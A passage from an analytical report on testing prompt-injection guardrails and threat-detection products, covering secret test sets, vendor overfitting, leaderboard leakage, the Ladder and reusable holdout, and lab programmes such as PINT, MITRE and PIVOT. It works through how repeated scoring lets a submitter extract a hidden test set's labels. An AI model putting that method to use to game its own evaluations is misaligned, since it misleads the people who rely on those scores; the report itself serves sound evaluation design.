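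A vendor that submits ten versions can gain little from luck, because the collection is huge. According to Biometric Update's *ROC set new highs in NIST biometrics testing for age estimation*, it contains 11.5 million photos, including police mugshots, webcam pictures from border crossings and immigration headshots. If the ten versions are equally good, NIST scores each on one million independent photos, and the size of the errors has a standard deviation of three years, the standard error of each version's average error is 0.003 years. The best of the ten should then look better than it is by about 0.005 years, or less than two days.

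Vendors still know what kinds of photo NIST uses, so a company that tunes its software to mugshots may do well in the test but worse on selfies taken in a dark bedroom. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) also describes the tested software as prototypes, so a buyer has to ask whether the vendor sells the same version.

Guardrail vendors would find this arrangement harder to accept. They would have to hand over a product that may depend on large models and frequent updates from the cloud, and the laboratory would have to run it offline so that it couldn't send the test prompts back to the vendor. The tested copy might then lack protections that customers get. For products that can run offline, though, NIST's method protects the test set better than a vendor's promise not to keep logs.

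### Lakera's PINT benchmark

Lakera, which developed the guardrail Lakera Guard, also created the Prompt Injection Test (PINT). Lakera's *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT* claims that vendors have overfitted to all public prompt injection benchmarks so much that the scores are uninformative. Lakera therefore withholds the PINT dataset and says it can create a new version if vendors overfit to it too.

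Lakera describes the first version of PINT as 3,007 English inputs, including attacks from public datasets, attacks from Lakera's private database, harmless texts that resemble attacks, chat messages and public documents. A vendor could have trained on many of these texts without seeing PINT. The public datasets are open to everyone, and some of the private attacks come from players of Lakera's game Gandalf, which is also the source of a dataset Lakera has published.

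The scoring code and results are public, but other vendors and researchers have to contact Lakera to get a score listed or request access to the data. Lakera can run its own product against the set at any time.

Lakera promises never to train Lakera Guard "directly" on the inputs. This rules out the crudest form of tuning, but Lakera could keep the promise and still use PINT scores to choose between versions or set the cut-off. It could also train on other attacks from the same private database. Fomin's results suggest that this could give it a considerable advantage over rivals without any data from that source.

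There is no evidence that Lakera has abused its position, and its own product didn't get a perfect score. *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) quotes a score of 92.5461% for Lakera Guard and interprets the rest as the share of inputs it misclassified. That interpretation can't be right for a set of 3,007 inputs, because 2,782 correct answers would give 92.5175% and 2,783 would give 92.5507%. Lakera may have weighted the categories or changed the size of the set.

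Lakera could easily reduce the conflict of interest. It could give the test set to an independent laboratory and stop testing its own product on that set during development. It could also publish each product's score with and without the attacks from Lakera's database. Buyers could then see whether Lakera Guard ranked first only when those attacks were included.

### How repeated scoring leaks a secret set

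A vendor can tune to prompts it never sees if it gets enough scores. In an extreme example, the secret set has 1,000 texts, half of them attacks, and the vendor submits 400 useless filters. Each filter turns the letters of a text into a scrambled number in its own way and flags the text if the number is even. Every filter is right about half the time, but by luck one scores 51.3% and another 48.9%.

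The vendor reverses the verdicts of every filter that scored below 50%, so that each of the 400 now agrees with the secret labels slightly more often than not. On average, each filter beats 50% by about 0.4 ÷ √1,000, or 1.3 percentage points. The vendor then builds one filter that follows the majority verdict of the 400. The small leads add up, so the combined filter gets about 69% of the secret set right, but it gets only 50% of new texts right.

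With *k* submissions and *n* test cases, the combined filter's expected accuracy on the secret set is about Φ(0.8√(*k*/*n*)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 1,000 test cases, the expected accuracy is 60% after 100 submissions and 84% after 1,600. No honest vendor would do this, but a team that keeps only the changes that raise its score gets a weaker form of the same effect.

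The simplest remedy is to limit submissions. At NIST's rate of one every four months, submitting the 400 filters would take 133 years. But honest vendors would also have to wait four months to find out whether a repair worked.

Coarse scores also help. If the laboratory rounds to the nearest five percentage points, almost nine in ten of the useless filters score 50%, so the vendor can't tell which ones to reverse. But rounded scores can still reveal small changes in a product near a rounding boundary. If a guardrail's unrounded score is 92.4%, catching one more of 1,000 attacks moves its published score from 90% to 95%. Letter grades and pass marks have the same weakness at their boundaries.

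### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a method that reports a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. They designed it for machine-learning competitions such as Kaggle's, where entrants can submit many times. The method uses the error rate, so a lower figure is better:

1. Choose a margin, and set the best reported error to infinity.
2. Measure the error of the next submission on the secret set.
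3. If it is lower than the best reported error minus the margin, round it to the nearest multiple of the margin and report it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, report the old best again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every submission.

With a margin of one percentage point, seven submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Measured error | Needed for a new score | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
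| 1 | 12.4% | Any result | 12% |
| 2 | 11.6% | Below 11% | 12% |
| 3 | 11.2% | Below 11% | 12% |
| 4 | 10.7% | Below 11% | 11% |
| 5 | 10.3% | Below 10% | 11% |
| 6 | 9.8% | Below 10% | 10% |
| 7 | 13.0% | Below 9% | 10% |

The vendor can't tell from the reports that its third version did better than its second, or that its seventh was the worst of all. The reported error can fall at most about 100 times, because each new score is at least one percentage point lower than the last and an error rate can't fall below zero. A vendor that submits many versions will therefore mostly receive scores it has already seen.

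Blum and Hardt's proof relies on this limit. They count every sequence of answers a participant could receive and show that there are few enough to keep the reported best close to the true best. In the worst case, the error in the Ladder's reported best grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. When a competition reports every score, the error can grow with the square root of that number, as in the example of the 400 filters.

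The guarantee is weak for a test set of normal size. With 100 submissions, a margin of one point and a million cases, Blum and Hardt's formula gives 95% confidence that the best reported score is within about 3.3 points of the true value. With 1,000 cases, the error bound is at least about 33 points whatever the margin, which is too loose to certify a guardrail.

Blum and Hardt got more encouraging results in experiments, where they used a version of the Ladder that requires a statistically significant improvement instead of a fixed margin. They attacked both the Ladder and Kaggle's scoring method, trying to create as much bias as possible. Kaggle's scores quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder's had only a small bias. On real entries from one Kaggle competition, the two methods' rankings didn't differ significantly. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so this result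 shows mainly that the Ladder did no harm.

A vendor can weaken the protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Guardrail laboratories can deal with this more easily than public competitions because they know which company sells each product.

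The Ladder has a more serious drawback for security products, because its reported score never gets worse. In the table, the seventh version makes more mistakes than the first, but the vendor still sees the sixth version's score of 10%. A certificate has to describe the version that customers use now. A laboratory could therefore use the Ladder for feedback during development and test the finished product once on a separate secret set.

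Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a related method in 2015, the reusable holdout. It suits a laboratory that has both a practice set and a secret set from the same source. For each submission, the laboratory compares the scores on the two sets. If they are close, it reports only the practice score, which the vendor could have computed anyway. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the secret score with a small random error added. Suppose the threshold is about two points. If a guardrail catches 92% of the practice attacks and 91% of the secret ones, the laboratory reports 92%. If it catches 92% and 80%, the laboratory reports a score near 80%, and the vendor learns that the guardrail is overfitted to the practice set. Each secret score reported reveals something about the secret set, so the laboratory allows only a fixed number before it replaces the set.

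### Checking a set that outsiders can't read

A serious objection to withholding test sets is that outsiders can't find invalid attacks, wrong labels and duplicates in prompts that only the laboratory can read, so a set can be bad for years without anyone noticing. HiddenLayer found such faults in public datasets because it could open the files, and its *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* calls public benchmarks "essential for transparency".

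A laboratory that withholds its test set can let outsiders partly check the quality of the prompts by releasing a random sample. AILuminate's public sample has 1,200 prompts from the same pool as the official set. If a careful reader found no faulty prompts among them, the share of faulty prompts in the pool would probably be below 0.25%, by the rule of three. A hand-picked sample would be much weaker evidence because the laboratory could include only the best prompts.

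MLCommons describes this sample inconsistently. Ghosh and colleagues and an MLCommons announcement describe it as a tenth of the practice set, but *Technical Users* describes it as a tenth of the official test. The first description is probably right. If the second were right, a developer could prepare for 1,200 of the 12,000 official prompts. A system with a 2% violation rate that learned to handle all 1,200 would reduce its rate to 1.8%, which would change its grade only if it were near a grade boundary.

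An outside auditor can read the whole test set, not just a sample, under a confidentiality agreement. It can also run the attacks without a guardrail to see whether they do harm, and confirm that the laboratory used the same cases for every product. If a vendor contests a miss, the auditor can examine the prompt and settle the dispute without showing it to the vendor. Vendors normally want to see the prompts they contest, and one that contests 50 different prompts out of 1,000 in each of four rounds could collect a fifth of the set. The laboratory has to choose an auditor that doesn't also work for the vendors, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

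The laboratory can also publish the whole test set after retiring it. Anyone can then check the old scores, although buyers who relied on a faulty score will already have bought the tool. Knowing that outsiders will eventually read the prompts should still make a laboratory more careful in writing them.

A laboratory that publishes its test file only after the test can use a cryptographic commitment to show that the file is the one it used. Before the test, the laboratory publishes a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. When it later releases the file, anyone can compute the hash again and compare. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

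The laboratory can also commit to each case separately by publishing a code for it, adding a long random string to each case so that a vendor can't test guesses against the codes. After it has published 1,000 codes, a public lottery picks 100 cases for it to reveal, so it can't favour its better ones. The other 900 stay secret. If 30 of the 1,000 cases were faulty, the chance that none of them would be among the 100 is about 4%.

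A commitment proves that the cases haven't changed, but not that the laboratory labelled the unrevealed ones correctly, recorded the results honestly, or kept the file from a favoured vendor. An auditor could check the labels and results, but if the laboratory secretly sent the file to one vendor, nobody might detect it until the laboratory tested that vendor's product on cases written afterwards.

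## Test sets renewed for each round

A laboratory that writes new test cases for each round has to keep them secret only until the round ends, when it retires them and can publish them. A vendor that finds the prompts in its server logs gains little, because the next round uses different ones. Outside researchers can check the published cases for faults while the results still matter to buyers.

MITRE, a US non-profit, renews the test set for each round of ATT&CK Evaluations, its yearly tests of products that watch company computers for intrusions. It keeps a public library of the attacks from past rounds, with each step written both for people to read and in a format that attack-simulation software can run.

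Publication also helps attackers, who can see which attacks got past a named product. A laboratory can reduce this risk by giving vendors time to fix the weaknesses before it publishes.

### New attacks, reworded attacks and testers who respond

A test set that a laboratory calls new may contain mostly old attack ideas. Suppose a vendor has trained its guardrail on all 100 attacks in a retired set. The laboratory could write 100 attacks based on different ideas, or reword each old attack ten times to get 1,000. The guardrail might catch 80% of the attacks based on different ideas but 97% of the reworded ones, because its training covered the same ideas.

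Rewording can't show how the guardrail handles an unfamiliar attack, and the effective sample size of the 1,000 variants may be little more than 100. MITRE has combined the two approaches by picking a threat for each round and carrying out the same technique in different ways, according to MITRE Engenuity's *Methodology Overview*.

A tester can also adapt to the product, trying a different attack when one fails. Fixed cases can understate what a persistent attacker achieves by learning from each failure, so a guardrail that stops 95% of fixed attacks may stop a much smaller share of determined attackers. However, the result of adaptive testing depends on the tester's skill and patience. A fair comparison needs the same limit on time or attempts for every product, and the report should state that limit.

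### NSS Labs' method for AI protection systems

In April 2026, NSS Labs (2026) released a test method with eight dimensions: prompt injection, data theft, resilience, accuracy in enforcing policies, security of agents and their tools, logging, performance, and integration with different models. A month earlier, NSS Labs (2026) had announced seven, without model integration. Its own summary of the method also lists eight areas, but includes "evasion techniques" instead of integration. NSS Labs accepted comments until 15 May, so the list may have changed again.

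The advertised size of the test is also hard to interpret. In March NSS Labs promised hundreds of thousands of "test case executions", and in April it promised hundreds of thousands of "attack variations". These counts could be very different. A tester that writes 20 variations of each of 1,000 attacks and runs every variation ten times has 200,000 executions but only 20,000 variations.

NSS Labs said in April that vendors don't get "full visibility into test cases in advance". Vendors may still see some, which could inflate a score just as vendor-supplied attacks can. NSS Labs could remove the doubt by publishing separate scores for the cases vendors had seen and those they hadn't. It hasn't said in its announcements whether it replaces the cases after a round or publishes the old ones, so it's unclear whether it renews the test set at all.

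Keysight Technologies, a maker of test equipment, is NSS Labs' lead partner and helps develop and run the test. The white papers that NSS Labs (2026) wrote with Amazon Web Services, F5 and Microsoft recommend moving towards guardrails outside the model, which all three companies sell. That advice may well be right, but NSS Labs should disclose whether the three companies saw more of the test than their competitors did.

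NSS Labs doesn't appear to have published any results from this test as of 7 October 2026. Nobody outside the programme can yet judge how difficult the attacks are or how much the products differ.

### Does SecureIQLab generate its attacks during the test?

SecureIQLab advertises an automated tester that responds to the product being tested. In March, SecureIQLab (2026) announced that AI agents on its platform, SOCx, generate and run scenarios in real time and learn from each assignment. Its head of engineering, Ahmed Garhy, warned that a platform with static scripts "will fall behind before results are published". Yet SecureIQLab refers to predefined test cases in the plan for its AI firewall test.

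The two descriptions can be reconciled in at least three ways:

- The agents write the prompts before the test, and SecureIQLab then freezes them. Every product faces the same attacks.
- The 32 scenarios are fixed, but the agents write new prompts for each product. The scores are comparable only if each product gets enough prompts for differences in difficulty to average out.
- The agents change their attacks according to how the product reacts. The score then also depends on how well the agents happened to do against that product.

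Agents that learn during a round could also make the test unfair, because the last product could face more experienced attackers than the first. If the agents attacked 18 equally good products one after another, and what they learned from each lowered the next product's detection rate by 0.3 percentage points, the last product would score about five points below the first. SecureIQLab could prevent this by letting the agents learn only between rounds.

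SecureIQLab says every test on the platform produces a complete audit trail. If it published the prompts from the audit trail after the round, readers could see which description is accurate. It should also say who reads the scenarios beforehand. According to its *Methodology*, it works with companies, governments and security vendors, and outside organisations help it validate scenarios.

### What vendors can prepare when they know the theme

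New test cases stop a vendor from passing by memorising old ones, but a vendor can still prepare if it knows the subject in advance. MITRE's evaluations show how much time it may have to prepare. Each round imitates real hacking groups and draws on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods. In *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, Trifiletti describes how staff study current threats and malware samples, choose the groups, and rebuild their methods as a realistic intrusion.

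MITRE (2024) announced on 30 January 2024 that the year's round would cover ransomware and North Korean attacks on Apple computers. Applications closed on 30 April, and MITRE Engenuity planned to start testing in the third quarter, so vendors had at least five months' notice of the theme. For an earlier round, MITRE Engenuity's *ATT&CK Evaluations* named the two hacking groups, Wizard Spider and Sandworm, in the call for participants.

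Lex Crumpton, the technical lead of the evaluations, said in an interview summarised by MITRE that vendors have a document on the techniques in scope but don't know which ones the testers will choose. The document is still very useful to vendors. Suppose a product detects 120 of the 200 techniques in a catalogue, or 60%, and 36 of the 60 techniques listed for the round. If the vendor closes 18 of the 24 gaps on the list, the product detects 54 of the 60, and its expected score is about 90% when the testers pick techniques from the list at random. Across the whole catalogue, it detects 138 of 200, or 69%.

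The work on those 18 gaps is a real improvement if every customer gets it, and MITRE wants vendors to do it. Its chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) that vendors can upgrade their products to prepare for the evaluation. The 90% will still mislead a buyer who reads it as a general detection rate.

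A bigger problem is a configuration that exists only for the test. IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR* calls MITRE's evaluation an open-book test, because vendors configure their products for the announced attacker and may change the settings during the run. MITRE allows such changes but marks the results that follow them. The article quotes a marketer at the vendor Exabeam who describes a "MITRE Mode" that nobody would use in normal operation. He works for a vendor, but CrowdStrike has also said that vendors can tune a product before the test and adjust it during the test.

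Kaspersky took the opposite view after an earlier round, arguing that knowing the group's name gives no serious advantage because the testers can carry out each technique in many ways. This is a good reason to doubt that vendors can memorise particular attacks, but it doesn't address the complaint about special settings, since a vendor can make its product unusually sensitive without knowing exactly which attacks to expect. MITRE had also invited participants to submit their own research on the attacker, and Kaspersky did, so at least one vendor may have helped shape the attack on its own product.

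Field Effect (2026), a vendor in MITRE's 2026 round, advertises that it makes no "scenario-specific adjustments". This is only the company's word, but the company presumably advertises it because it expects buyers to suspect such adjustments.

### PIVOT, where the attackers stay secret

SE Labs, a London laboratory, tests cyber threat detection products in a new programme called PIVOT. Poireault (2026) reported in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that the laboratory began attacking the products in July, unveiled the full programme on 15 September, and expects to publish results in January 2027. The participants include Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos.

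All products face the same attack scenarios. According to SE Labs' *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics*, the laboratory doesn't disclose the hacking groups until testing is complete. SE Labs publishes its method beforehand and tells vendors when the test starts and ends, but not when attacks will occur.

| | MITRE's evaluations | PIVOT |
|---|---|---|
| What vendors know beforehand | The theme, and in some rounds the groups | The method, but not the groups |
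| Changes to settings during the test | Allowed, and marked in the results | In the pilot, only updates that all customers received |
| Disclosure afterwards | Detailed attack plans | The groups, and results for each product |
| Outside check | Anyone can rerun the published attacks | Gartner and Forrester examine the evidence before publication |

The rule on updates comes from SE Labs' *Inside the PIVOT Pilot*. It addresses the "MITRE Mode" complaint better than secrecy does, because a vendor that can't change its settings has to accept the false alarms they cause. But the rule works only if the initial settings are realistic. SE Labs encourages vendors to submit a typical customer configuration and prohibits artificial ones, so its staff have to be able to recognise an artificial configuration.

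Vendors can still make educated guesses about the attackers. SE Labs' *Review Guides* lists the groups in eleven attack sets the laboratory has used, and the Russian group APT29 appears in five of them. SE Labs updates these sets as attackers change their methods, and sometimes mixes them. It hasn't tied PIVOT to any particular set, but a vendor would probably prepare for APT29 first.

The pilot also gave vendors the advantage of seeing their results privately before deciding whether to enter the public test. SE Labs named Cisco and Trend Micro among the pilot's participants, but neither is among the five vendors named in September. They may have joined without an announcement or stayed out for unrelated reasons, but the final report should make clear which pilot participants are missing.

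### Why vendors left MITRE's test

The number of participants in MITRE's main evaluation fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the 2025 round, saying they wanted to concentrate on their products. Clancy agreed that taking part requires a lot of staff time. He also conceded that MITRE may have made the test too hard that year, and that a forum where vendors helped set its objectives had lapsed.

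A manager at ManageEngine, another vendor, pointed to two changes, the counting of alerts from 2024 and the addition of cloud systems in 2025. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, called the evaluations "vendor theater" and said companies spent heavily on them for publicity. CrowdStrike nevertheless took part in the 2025 round.

There isn't enough evidence to conclude that vendors moved to PIVOT because it hides the attackers. CrowdStrike and Sophos were among the 11 participants that MITRE (2025) listed in December, so for them PIVOT may be an addition rather than a replacement. Palo Alto Networks is the clearest case of a company that left one test and joined the other, but it hasn't publicly connected the two decisions. Its wish to save engineers' time is hard to reconcile with joining a six-month test, unless a test with no announced theme takes less preparation.

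The vendors' published reasons for joining are promotional. Simon Reed, Sophos's research chief, came closest to naming tuning as a reason when he said in SE Labs' press release that PIVOT shows which products really stop threats, "not just tuning for test conditions".

MITRE has also changed its test. Its Center for Threat-Informed Defense promises a unified scoring framework and "no vendor-controlled results" for the 2026 round (*RSAC Conference 2026*, 2026). No results from that round appear to be available yet.

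### Comparing rounds with an unchanged reference product

When every round has new attacks, a lower score may mean a worse product or a harder test. Clancy said that MITRE's evaluations shouldn't serve as a benchmark over time, because each differs greatly from the last. The units can also change. In the 2021 round, one attack step could produce several detections, so dividing detections by steps could give more than 100%.

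A laboratory can estimate the change in difficulty by testing the same version of a reference product in both rounds.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference product, unchanged | 90% | 82% | −8 points |
| Vendor's product, updated | 92% | 85% | −7 points |

The reference product hasn't changed, so its loss of eight points is an estimate of how much harder the new attacks are. If they are equally harder for the vendor's product, it should have scored 84% without any improvement. It scored 85%, so it gained one point relative to the reference:

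relative change = (85 − 92) − (82 − 90) = +1 point

"Equally harder" here means that both products lose the same number of percentage points. A different assumption can reverse the result. The reference's misses rose from 10% to 18%, a factor of 1.8. If harder attacks multiply every product's misses by the same factor, the vendor's should have risen from 8% to 14.4%. They rose to 15%, so under this assumption the product got slightly worse. When two reasonable assumptions give opposite results, the laboratory should report that it can't tell whether the product got better or worse.

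The relative change may also be partly due to chance. With 1,000 independent attacks in each round and a correlation of 0.5 between the two products' results on the same attack, its 95% margin of error is about 2.9 points. The laboratory would need roughly 8,500 attacks per round to reduce the margin to one point.

A widely used product can be a poor reference. Attackers often try out their methods on such products, so if the laboratory collects new attacks from the internet, the reference may miss unusually many of them. Every other product would then appear to have improved. As with control guardrails, using several references reduces this risk.

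If the laboratory can still run the vendor's old version, a simpler option is to test both versions on the new attacks. If the old version catches 83% of them and the updated one catches 85%, the update added two percentage points on those attacks, and the laboratory doesn't need to assume anything about how hard they are. This is often impossible for a cloud guardrail because the vendor has already replaced the old version.

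Retired attacks can also help estimate the effect of tuning. Suppose the vendor's updated product catches 97% of the round 1 attacks, which are now public, up from 92% before the update. It gained five points on the public attacks but only one relative point on the new ones. If the assumption about equal difficulty holds, the other four points are an estimate of that effect.

### What renewal costs

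Fewer people have read new test cases, so their faults are less likely to have been found. A laboratory that uses the same set for years can remove a faulty case after the first complaint, which improves the set for the next round. If it renews the set, each round brings new faults, and outsiders find them only after the laboratory has published the scores. The laboratory could find most of the attacks that can't do harm by running every new attack without a guardrail before the round, but this would make each case more expensive.

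The difficulty of a new test set is also harder to judge in advance. MITRE had years of practice, but Clancy admitted that it suspected it had misjudged the difficulty of the 2025 round. Testing the prompts on a few products that won't be in the evaluation can help with calibration, provided their vendors don't receive the prompts.

Renewing a test set also takes labour. MITRE has 12 to 15 people working on its evaluations. SE Labs estimates that tests in which people imitate attackers can take eight weeks or more, and acknowledges that automated tools are faster and cheaper. If writing and checking one guardrail attack takes an hour, 1,000 new attacks take one person about six months. A laboratory that used 1,000 new attacks every quarter would need two people to write and check them, and more time to write the harmless cases.

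Replacing only part of the set saves some of this work. A laboratory could write 400 new attacks for each round, keep 600 old ones secret, and publish separate scores for the two groups. The old attacks make rounds easier to compare, but hosted vendors have probably received them already, so a pass should depend on the new ones. With only 400 independent attacks, the margin of error for a 90% detection rate is about 2.9 points, compared with 1.9 points for 1,000. For guardrails, the wider margin is probably acceptable, because attacks change quickly and a more precise score on familiar prompts is less useful to a buyer.
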